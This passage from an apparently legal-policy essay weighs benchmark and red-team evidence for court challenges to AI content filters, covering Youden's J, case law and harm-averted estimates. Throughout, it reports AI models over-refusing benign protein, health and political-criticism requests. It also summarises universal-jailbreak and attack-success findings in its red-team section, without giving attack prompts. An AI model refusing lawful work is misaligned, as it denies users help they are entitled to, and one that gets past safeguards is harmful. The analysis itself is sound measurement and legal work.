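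The hard subset may contain many labelling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8 percent of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic, which would be roughly 1,450 of the 80,000. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than harmless ones, so selecting the prompts that models refuse will also pick up the mislabelled ones. Even a modest share of those 1,450 could make up much of a subset of 1,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that, in two models' internal representations, the hard prompts are closer to harmful requests than the full set is. That would happen whether the hard prompts only sound dangerous or some of them really are harmful. Someone should recheck the hard subset's labels before a lawyer cites it.

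OR-Bench is also still in use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* dataset contains replies from 26 models to 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts. With 150 prompts, a refusal rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish models with similar refusal rates.

### Biology requests and Youden's J

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May on 141 requests for help with protein research. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and those in each set share a task but differ in the target protein. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Each model received every prompt five times, and a panel of AI judges classified the replies. The researchers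 also wrote 15 explicit requests to optimize something harmful, which any well-calibrated model should refuse.

The refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A raw refusal rate can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Youden's J is a simple measure of that:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

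A perfect filter has a J of 1. A filter that refuses everything, nothing or a random selection has a J of about 0, and one that refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones has a negative J.

Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3 percent of the dual-use prompts but also 91.5 percent of the benign ones, so its J, the difference between the two rates, is only 0.038. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 percent of the dual-use prompts and 3.0 percent of the benign ones, for a J of 0.787. Kimi ranks first by refusal rate but thirteenth by J, while Grok rises from seventh to first.

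The second ranking depends on treating the dual-use prompts as harmful, although they describe legitimate research. In one, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward a treatment. A court might consider all 141 prompts lawful and only the other 15 harmful. The next table shows J calculated three ways. Weidener and colleagues report the first two, and the third counts a refusal of any of the 141 prompts as an error.

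| Model | Refusal rate, all 141 prompts | J: dual-use against benign | J: openly harmful against benign | J: openly harmful against all 141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 0.787 | 0.970 | 0.537 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 | −0.100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 | 0.882 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.054 |

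Gemini scores poorly in the first J column but has the best score of all 19 models in the last. Its filter is the same in every column, and only the definition of a harmful request changes. An expert who reports a J in court should therefore explain which prompts count as harmful and why.

The last two columns rest on only 15 harmful prompts. Each was tried five times, but the resulting 75 trials are not independent. A model that refused all 15 prompts might still answer up to about 18 percent of similar ones. Gemini's score is also better because it counts only refusals. Gemini gave partial answers, with caveats and omissions, to 64.3 percent of the dual-use prompts, and a court that treated weakened answers as lost speech would judge it less favorably.

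J also gives the two error rates equal weight, which the law does not. A filter that refuses 100 percent of harmful requests and 33 percent of harmless ones has a J of 0.67, and so does one that refuses 70 percent and 3 percent. The second filter burdens far less speech but stops less harm, so it would fail as an alternative to the first under strict scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, it might be good evidence that the first is not narrowly tailored. A court should see both refusal rates as well as the difference between them.

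Even the refusal rate for harmless requests can hide large differences between tasks. The four Anthropic models in the study refused about 44 percent of the harmless prompts overall. They refused 10 percent of those about predicting a protein's structure and 84 percent of those about designing an enzyme, although both groups concerned ordinary human proteins.

### Health questions and images

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied OR-Bench's method to medicine. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts, had a model rewrite them into 39,886 borderline ones, and kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven moderation models classified as harmless. On about 1,000 hard prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1 percent and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1 percent.

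The researchers tested 30 models and called a prompt hard if ten or more of them refused it, so the average refusal rate on hard prompts had to be at least a third. It was about 42 percent. Because this figure reflects how the researchers chose the prompts, a lawyer could not use it as evidence that medical chatbots refuse two-fifths of borderline questions. Differences between models on the same prompts are more informative, but they also depend on which 30 models the researchers chose, because prompts that several similar models refuse are more likely to count as hard.

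Some of the hard prompts may not be harmless. Human reviewers checked the categories of a sample of the original harmful prompts, but the researchers used the moderation models to determine which rewrites were safe. They later had another model, Grok-4, sort the hard prompts by intent, and one of the groups they reported results for was "malicious".

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a similar benchmark for image generators, *OVERT*, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. They tested systems that are now old, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they accessed through both its developer interface and the ChatGPT website.

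| DALL-E 3 | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 0.387 |
| ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 0.246 |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions used the same filtering mechanisms, with stricter settings on the website. If so, the stricter settings blocked 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 33 points more of the harmless ones. Researchers usually test through the developer interface because it is easier to automate, so their results may not describe the filter the public faces.

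For prompts about illegal activities, two image generators refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. DALL-E 3's website version refused 74 percent of the harmless prompts and 67 percent of the harmful ones, but the gap could be chance because the test used only 100 prompts of each kind. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5 percent of the harmless prompts and 58.4 percent of the harmful ones, with about 200 of each, so refusing prompts at random would have worked better.

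OVERT can't settle anything about Minnesota's nudification ban, because it tests images made from written descriptions and not edits to uploaded photographs.

Benchmark results also conflict on whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests. In OR-Bench, models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more hard but harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and Cheng and colleagues found almost the same correlation for images. A state could cite these results to argue that a safer filter inevitably blocks more harmless speech. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which gave 72 models paired harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot, found no significant correlation. One likely reason is that OR-Bench's hard prompts closely resemble harmful ones, so caution leads to more wrongful refusals, whereas most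 models in the robot study refused fewer than a tenth of the harmless instructions. A correlation across models also can't show that a particular filter had to make its mistakes. Llama 2, for example, made far fewer wrongful refusals after Meta removed a few lines of instructions.

### Refusals that depend on the target of criticism

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, tested ten models in March to see whether they criticize some governments more readily than others (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). It asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no laws against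 such criticism or rarely enforce them.

The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive governments and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Grading errors can't plausibly explain the gap, since the automated grader agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample and its mistakes showed no pattern. General caution about the restrictive countries is also an unlikely explanation, because the models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government 41 percent of the time for both groups. They refused more than 90 percent of requests involving violence, with almost no difference between the groups.

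Individual models varied widely around that average. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of those about the permissive governments and 30 percent of those about the restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent and 59 percent, respectively. Claude's results also suggest that speech laws explain only part of the pattern. It refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, compared with an average of 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, later safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these.

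The researchers wrote in English, connected from Australia and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters. The study therefore measures the underlying models, and its results may not match what people see in a chatbot.

Uneven refusals raise a separate constitutional problem if an American government causes them. A government discriminates by viewpoint when it restricts one opinion on a subject but not the opposite one, and courts treat this as more serious than restricting a whole subject. An overall error rate, even a low one, can't show whether a filter is neutral. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for campaign leaflets, half supporting the governor and half opposing, and a state law leads it to refuse 40. The false-positive rate is only 0.4 percent. But if all 40 refusals fall on the governor's opponents, their rate is 0.8 percent and the supporters' rate is zero. Refusing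 40 of the supporters' requests as well would remove the imbalance but double the lost speech.

The Oversight Board study doesn't establish viewpoint discrimination in this legal sense. Every flyer and limerick it requested was critical, so it shows that refusals depend on the target but not whether they depend on the opinion. A direct test would also request flyers praising the Saudi government and compare the refusal rates. The First Amendment also doesn't restrain foreign governments, so a model would not violate it by absorbing Thailand's ban on insulting the king.

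American officials, however, are taking an interest in the political slant of AI output. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) compares the Board's findings with a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The commission is concerned that companies secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. Calvert considers that premise speculative but thinks the Board found a real problem. If a company changed its filter because of such a policy, running the same paired prompts before and after the change could show whether one side's requests had become harder to make. The earlier results would also give challengers a baseline, which they usually lack when they try to trace a company's refusals to official pressure.

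### From a benchmark score to a legal claim

A benchmark score is a poor estimate of how often a filter blocks lawful requests in everyday use, because researchers choose prompts that are likely to provoke refusals. Cui and colleagues built their own benchmark because a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of a benchmark's harmless prompts and 0.01 percent of all other lawful requests. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.07 percent if one lawful request in 1,000 resembles the benchmark, and about 3 percent if one in 20 does. The company running the model could use its logs to find the share of lawful requests that resemble the benchmark, but the calculation would still overstate the false-positive rate if the researchers had kept only the borderline prompts that models refused.

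This also explains why two very different refusal rates for Anthropic's filters can both be right. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of RefusalBench's benign prompts, while Anthropic reported that one of its classifiers refused 0.05 percent of ordinary queries. The figures come from different models and different layers of filtering, but even a single filter could produce both, because few ordinary queries ask for protein designs.

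The judges in the library case accepted Edelman's list of blocked pages as evidence even though it wasn't a random sample. Those pages were real, and each had a publisher who lost readers. But when a model refuses a prompt that a researcher invented, it hasn't blocked a member of the public. A challenger would need to show that real users make similar requests, perhaps through testimony from the biologists or political activists who make them.

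A second problem is that none of these benchmarks defines a harmless prompt by American free-speech law.

| Test | What determined that a prompt should pass |
|---|---|
| XSTest | The judgment of the researchers who wrote it |
| OR-Bench | A majority vote of three AI models |
| Health-ORSC-Bench | At least four of seven moderation models |
| OVERT | One AI model, with human checks on a sample |
| RefusalBench | Official and scientific classifications of the target protein |
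| Oversight Board study | International human rights law |

This can lead to mistakes in both directions. One of the supposedly harmless medical prompts asks how to reinterpret the colors in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about pigment cells. Fifteen models refused it, but the resulting speech might be unprotected if the user planned to defraud patients. XSTest's unsafe prompts include requests for arguments in favor of discrimination. The benchmark counts a refusal as correct, but most such arguments are protected speech, so a court could count the refusal as a false positive. The Oversight Board study comes closest to the constitutional standard, because criticism of a government is not on the Supreme Court's list of unprotected categories. Lawyers could relabel a small benchmark such as XSTest fairly cheaply.

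Grading errors affect measured refusal rates more than they affect how models rank. Röttger and colleagues graded replies by hand, with a program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and with GPT-4. The program counted one reply as a refusal because it began by expressing sympathy for a dead hamster. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the rate of full or partial refusals to safe prompts was 59.6 percent by hand grading, 48.4 percent by phrase search and 36 percent by GPT-4. All three methods ranked the five models in the same order. Testers who grade enough replies by hand can correct the rates with the method described in the previous section.

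The definition of a refusal can matter as much as the judge. Weidener and colleagues define their main refusal measure in two ways. One counts direct refusals and empty or off-topic replies, while the other counts direct refusals and evasive replies. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the first gives a refusal rate of 31.0 percent and the second 42.1 percent. The researchers also had to replace two of their three judges for a follow-up test because the originals were unavailable. One replacement judge labelled 58 percent of the replies it reviewed non-responsive, although many of these were long technical answers. An expert who repeats a benchmark a year later with new judges may therefore get a different result for the same model.

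The model a benchmark tested is also unlikely to be the one in dispute. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3 percent of RefusalBench's benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent, so a challenger who cited the older figure would have understated the newer model's refusal rate by more than half. Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt. When Weidener and colleagues tried four system prompts, the rates of the two Anthropic models varied by less than seven percentage points, but those of other companies' models varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because of one prompt that told the model to refuse when in doubt. A useful benchmark report therefore records the date, model version, access route and system prompt, and keeps the full replies so that others can regrade them.

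### What paired prompts can show

Comparisons on identical prompts are still useful despite these objections. Testing a filter on two prompts that differ in only one respect can show what triggers a refusal, which a log of ordinary traffic rarely can. And running two filters on the same prompts ensures that a difference in their scores doesn't come from a difference in their users.

The pairs need to match closely, however. In the toxin example from RefusalBench, the dual-use prompt not only changes the target but also names a different software tool, asks for tighter binding and includes the words "toxin" and "select agent", the American legal term for a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. A filter that only searched for those words could refuse the prompt without assessing the risk. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully rule out that keywords explain some of their results.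 Testing several paraphrases of each prompt would help check for this.

Closely matched pairs of requests would be useful in the Minnesota case. A tester could take photographs of consenting adults and ask Grok to put each person in a full-length wetsuit and then in a bikini. The ban may cover the bikini edit but should not cover the wetsuit edit, so refusing the wetsuit edit would suggest that xAI blocks more than the statute requires. Sending the same requests from Minnesota and Wisconsin would show whether the law caused the extra refusals. The test would not measure how many people want such edits, but it would help separate the statute's breadth from the company's caution.

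Weidener and colleagues gave the same 141 prompts to successive versions of Claude Opus. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. If the two versions were equally strict and the prompts independent, the chance of all 23 changes going in the same direction would be about one in four million. Of the 23 prompts, 21 concerned ordinary human proteins. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt.

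A challenger could argue that version 4.7 blocked more lawful science than version 4.6 without improving safety, which would make 4.6 a less restrictive alternative. But 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not have detected an improvement. The prompts were also direct, and someone who wants help with a weapon may disguise the request. Version 4.7 might stop more disguised requests, but only a test that deliberately tries to get around the filter could show this.

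## What can red-team data show about the harm a filter prevents?

Red-team data are the results of authorised tests in which people or programs try to obtain harmful output despite a filter, often by disguising their requests.

Courts need evidence of the harm a filter prevents because a burden on speech is excessive only in relation to what it achieves. Suppose two filters have the same false-positive rate and each block 4,000 lawful requests a month. One prevents a poisoning. The other blocks a would-be poisoner who then finds the same information in a library, so it restricts just as much lawful speech without preventing the harm.

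### What the usual measures estimate

A jailbreak is any method of getting past a filter. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so it is more useful to someone whose plan has many steps.

| Measure | What it estimates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of a chosen set of attacks that obtain harmful output | The choice of attacks, the number of tries, the grading |
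| Expert time to a first success | The skilled work needed to discover a weakness | The testers' skill, access and luck |
| Bounty result | Whether anyone will reveal a weakness for the prize on offer | The size of the prize, the number of participants |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. A red-team test is useful mainly as evidence about future attacks, just as a trial is useful mainly as evidence about future patients. The attack success rate therefore means little until the tester specifies what counts as harmful output, what the attackers want and what resources they have. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and do so accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI testing often compares mismatched rates, which is like comparing two-year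 survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

The number of tries an attacker gets is easy to overlook. If each try has an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who gets 20 tries has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the standard used to judge it, usually the company's policy. Some answers that violate the policy would be lawful to publish, so a court could not treat every successful attack as a harm that the government may prevent.

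### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

The results below come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a report by The Decoder on a later test by the institute, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
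|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First Constitutional Classifiers | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Anthropic | The same method, in a public bounty | One universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic | Second-generation classifiers | One high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours; no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Biology safeguards of two systems released six months apart | Universal jailbreaks after 10 minutes and after more than 7 hours |
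| UK AI Security Institute, via The Decoder | Cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak after 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Four leading models | $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5; none found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost above $14,000 |

The best filters have become much harder to bypass, most of all in biology, but by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The institute suggests that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend without blocking beneficial work. If so, filters would also be easiest to tailor narrowly for those subjects.

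"No universal jailbreak" means different things in different rows. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. In the second-generation test, Cunningham and colleagues looked for attacks that drew answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that drew full answers to only seven of the eight would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by theirs.

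A lawyer also has to cite evidence of benefit and burden from the same filter. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement described a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human testing but refused far too many harmless requests. The improved version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, had shown similar strength only against synthetic attacks. Citing the human testing together with the 0.38-point increase would combine results from two different filters.

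Counts of blocked activity are weaker evidence than any of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models but can create friction for harmless users. A filter that blocked ten times as much of everything would produce the same figure.

A model can recognise an open request and still miss a disguised one, so good results on a refusal benchmark don't guarantee good results in red-team tests. Grok 4.20 led RefusalBench's ranking in May, but two months later Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. This comparison is only suggestive because the versions differ.

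### From a successful attack to actual harm

Professional testers are not a representative sample of the people who misuse AI. They are usually more skilled and sometimes have help that no outsider would get. For example, Anthropic gave American and British government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. But real attackers are more numerous, can keep trying for months, and may need only one person to publish a method that works.

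How long experts take to break a filter is, by itself, weak evidence of the filter's effect on beginners. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but a novice who finds the method on a forum needs hardly any time.

The value of a filter that stops only casual users depends on the harm. A student who wants a fake nude of a classmate will often give up after a refusal, so even a weak filter might prevent much of that abuse. A professional hacking group will keep trying, so a filter it can defeat in an afternoon prevents little of the harm the group would cause.

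Failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is compatible with a rate of one every 570 hours or so, and a few hundred users could together spend that long trying in a day. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but a new method of attack can defeat a filter that has resisted all the old ones. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its newer system. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

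Test results can also understate a filter's current strength. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but, according to The Decoder, the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

Even a successful attack may not produce anything dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Anthropic also found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, cutting its score on a graduate-level science test from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. A better test would grade each answer against what the unprotected model would have written.

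### When the same help is available elsewhere

A filter prevents harm only if the user can't easily get equally good help from another source. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks uses this principle. The first step is to assess how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and scoring stops if it takes them no further. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same output adds nothing now that every scanner detects it.

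Developers should be careful about arguing that a bypassed filter released nothing harmful, because challengers can use the same argument to say that the filter blocks too much. When a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the model's genuine outputs contained only general information from public sources and offered no meaningful help in causing harm, Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* in June 2026. If that is right, blocking those outputs would have prevented no harm, and any lawful user refused them would have lost speech for no benefit.

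The best evidence on whether ordinary sources can substitute for AI models comes from a British experiment. Non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and others with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This doesn't mean that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed, because odds differ from probabilities. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply about 34 percent of the AI group, and if 1 percent had succeeded, about 4.5 percent. Either way, the internet alone was a poor substitute. The experiment measured only writing, and producing a working virus takes more than a usable protocol.

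Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be a closer substitute. Users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these models and switch off any added filters. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that recent open models matched the cybersecurity abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who is refused by one chatbot can also try another company's, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some chatbots are hundreds of times cheaper to break than others.

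In constitutional law, a law is underinclusive when it does not restrict other speech or conduct that causes the same harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, calling it "wildly underinclusive" because the state had not restricted violent cartoons and books. The majority considered this enough by itself to defeat the law, because it made the justices doubt that the state was really pursuing the goal it claimed.

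A law that required filters on commercial chatbots but not on downloadable models would face a similar objection. The state could answer that a delay of several months gives defenders time to fix software or prepare treatments. It could also cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to address only part of a problem. The delay argument is strongest for new capabilities and weak for a filter that blocks help that has been available from open models for a year. Extending the mandate to every model would answer the objection, but it would also block more lawful speech.

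### Turning blocked attacks into harms averted

An expert who wanted to estimate the benefit of a filter could use this formula:

harm averted = people who try × drop in success rate × share with no other source × added chance of an attack × deaths per attack

Suppose 100 people a year seriously seek help with a mass poisoning, and the filter cuts their success rate in getting that help from 86 to 4.4 percent, the figures Anthropic reported for its first classifiers. Suppose also that half of them have no equally good source, that full help adds 0.2 percentage points to each such person's chance of carrying out an attack, and that an attack kills 1,000 people. The filter then averts about 82 expected deaths a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

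| Change | Expected deaths averted per year |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| The filter stops every attempt | 86 |
| Each person can make 50 independent tries | 11 |
| 99% have another source | 1.6 |
| Full help adds only 0.002 points | 0.8 |
| Full help adds 2 points | 816 |

Red-team data can help estimate the filter's success rate, but the number of deaths averted depends far more on how much the model's help increases the chance of an attack. Varying that assumption across a plausible range changes the result a thousandfold, while a perfect filter would avert only four more expected deaths than the original estimate. The number of lawful requests blocked per death averted, which matters for tailoring, varies just as much. If the filter blocks 48,000 lawful requests a year, that number is about 590 in the first row, about 59,000 in the fifth and about 59 in the last.

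In *Brown*, the majority wrote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". A challenger could quote this against a mandate to make a good filter slightly stronger. The state would reply that each percentage point in the first row of the table represents about one life a year, while the last few points in *Brown* represented teenagers who were able to buy a video game.

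Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a more detailed model that uses time instead of success rates. Experts estimate how long novices are willing to spend on an attack and how their chance of success grows with time. Red-teamers then measure how much time the filter adds. The model compares expected harm with the protected assistant to expected harm with no assistant, which gives the risk that remains. To find the harm the filter prevents, an expert would instead compare the protected assistant with an unprotected one.

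A simplified model shows how to interpret expert hours. Suppose the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution averaging 200 hours, they have no other source of help, and getting past the filter takes a fixed number of hours, *E*, at the start. The filter then reduces the risk by 1 − e^(−*E*/200). A filter that takes ten minutes to get past reduces the risk by 0.08 percent, and one that takes seven hours reduces it by 3.4 percent. If novices need fifty times as long as experts, a filter that takes an expert seven hours takes a novice 350, and the reduction is 83 percent. So the benefit depends mostly on how much slower novices are than experts, and it is close to zero if somebody publishes the jailbreak.

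Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They recommend choosing assumptions that overstate the remaining risk, which is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release an AI model. But a court weighing lost speech needs a fair estimate of the filter's benefit, and cautious assumptions could make the filter look more necessary than it is.

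### How much proof of harm have courts demanded?

California conceded in *Brown* that it could not show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to children. It asked the Supreme Court to defer to the legislature's prediction, but the Court held that ambiguous proof was not enough under strict scrutiny. Most of the studies showed only correlation, and the effects were tiny and about the same as those of watching Bugs Bunny cartoons.

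*Brown* was the first free-speech case in which the Supreme Court used the phrase "direct causal link", according to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*. The majority did not quite say that every content-based law needs one. A year later, four justices treated such a link as a requirement in *United States v. Alvarez*, which struck down a law against lying about military medals.

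The Supreme Court deferred much more to legislators in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*, which concerned a federal law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that the stations would otherwise lose their audiences and fail. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and, in a passage quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2011), said courts should "accord substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". But Congress still had to produce evidence. In 1994 the justices sent the case back because the record contained too little of it, and they upheld the law in 1997 only after the parties had added more.

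*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to restrict speech because of its content. American activists wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups how to use international law and resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such training, accepting the judgment of Congress and the executive that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence and make the groups look legitimate. The government did not have to prove that the activists' training would lead to an attack.

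If the blocked output is unprotected, the state needs only a rational basis. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld limits on selling sexual magazines to minors even though nobody had shown that the magazines caused harm.

### Which approach fits rare catastrophes?

The argument for deferring to lawmakers is that proof of the harm may come only after a disaster. If AI helped someone cause a mass-casualty attack about once a century, there would be roughly a 90 percent chance of seeing none in the first ten years. Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Brown* also urged judges not to dismiss lawmakers' views on new technology too quickly, although he agreed that California's law was too imprecise to uphold.

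But ten years could also pass without an attack if the danger didn't exist. If a prediction of catastrophe were enough, a legislature could justify almost any restriction by imagining enough deaths. *Humanitarian Law Project* is also narrower than it first appears. The justices relied on the government's expertise in foreign affairs, which a state legislature lacks. The ban also covered only speech coordinated with listed groups, so people remained free to speak independently. A mandatory AI filter would refuse requests from students and researchers with no connection to any attacker.

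Courts would do better to defer only on questions that nobody can test, such as how many people will attempt a biological attack next year or how many would die. Researchers can test whether a filter slows novices down, whether an open model gives the same help, and whether that help improves a novice's work. No court has adopted this division, but it is consistent with the results of both cases. California lost when it relied on a link that psychologists had studied for years without finding much. In the other case, no study could have shown what a terrorist group would do with free legal training.

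On this approach, a state could defend a filter on virology questions without waiting for an epidemic, but it would need to repeat something like the British protocol experiment with one group using the filtered model and another using the best open model. If the groups did equally well, the state's predictions about deaths would not justify the filter, because there would be little evidence that it prevented any of them.

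## How could a filter be shown to be the least restrictive means?

Under strict scrutiny, a state that has shown its required filter prevents harm must also show that no available alternative would prevent at least as much harm while blocking less lawful speech. Measuring only the required filter can't establish this, because the test compares it with the alternatives.

### Comparing filters on two axes

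Draw a graph with one point for each filter. The horizontal axis shows *b*, the number of lawful requests the filter blocks in a month, and the vertical axis shows *h*, the harm it prevents. The required filter, A, fails if an available alternative, B, meets both conditions:

*b*(B) < *b*(A) and *h*(B) ≥ *h*(A)

On the graph, B is to the left of A and no lower. Because *Ashcroft* requires an alternative to be at least as effective, a filter even slightly lower than A doesn't rule out A as the least restrictive means, however much speech it would save.

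European courts apply nearly the same test, which they call necessity. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (2019) describes a measure as necessary if no alternative infringes the right less and promotes the goal at least as well. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this reasoning when it struck down a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits, which shoppers might have mistaken for chocolate. A label would have protected shoppers equally well without stopping sales.

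A low false-positive rate does not by itself show that a filter is the least restrictive means. A filter that blocks 0.05 percent of lawful requests fails this test if another filter stops the same harm and blocks only 0.01 percent, while one that blocks 5 percent passes if every less restrictive measure lets more harm through.

Changing a classifier's threshold usually makes it block more of both harmful and harmless content, or less of both. One setting is therefore rarely less restrictive than another and at least as effective. The exception is a filter whose extra strictness adds no protection, as XSTest suggested was true of Llama 2's original system prompt. Otherwise, a challenger needs to identify a better classifier or a different kind of measure.

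Weakened answers complicate the horizontal axis because the user loses only part of the answer. A tester could calculate *b* twice, counting weakened answers first as blocked and then as passed. The case that an alternative is less restrictive is much stronger if it blocks less by both measures.

### Narrower rules and better classifiers

The most obvious alternative to a filter is a narrower version of it. Anthropic chose its broad biology filter for Fable 5 because building a more precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The precise filter did not exist at launch, so it only became an available alternative two months later, after Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside experts and retrained it. The retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by 85 percent.

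That figure covers only the horizontal axis. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no missed-harm rate for either version. A challenger could therefore show that the newer filter blocks less, but not that it prevents as much harm as the older one.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a similar improvement in cybersecurity. It describes the change both as 60 percent fewer false positives and as about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but these are different measures. Part of the drop came from a looser rule, which lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws but not write attacks that exploit them. If the old filter intervened 100 times, and 50 of those interventions stopped searches that the new rule permits, the new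 rule would halve the interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate. To call the looser filter equally effective, a challenger would need evidence that allowing these searches hasn't helped attackers.

Invisible safeguards could also target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company apologized for using them and said that visible safeguards would be easier to get around, so they would block more harmless requests for a while. An invisible filter might therefore block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than a visible filter, but still be a poor alternative because users can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

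### Partial answers

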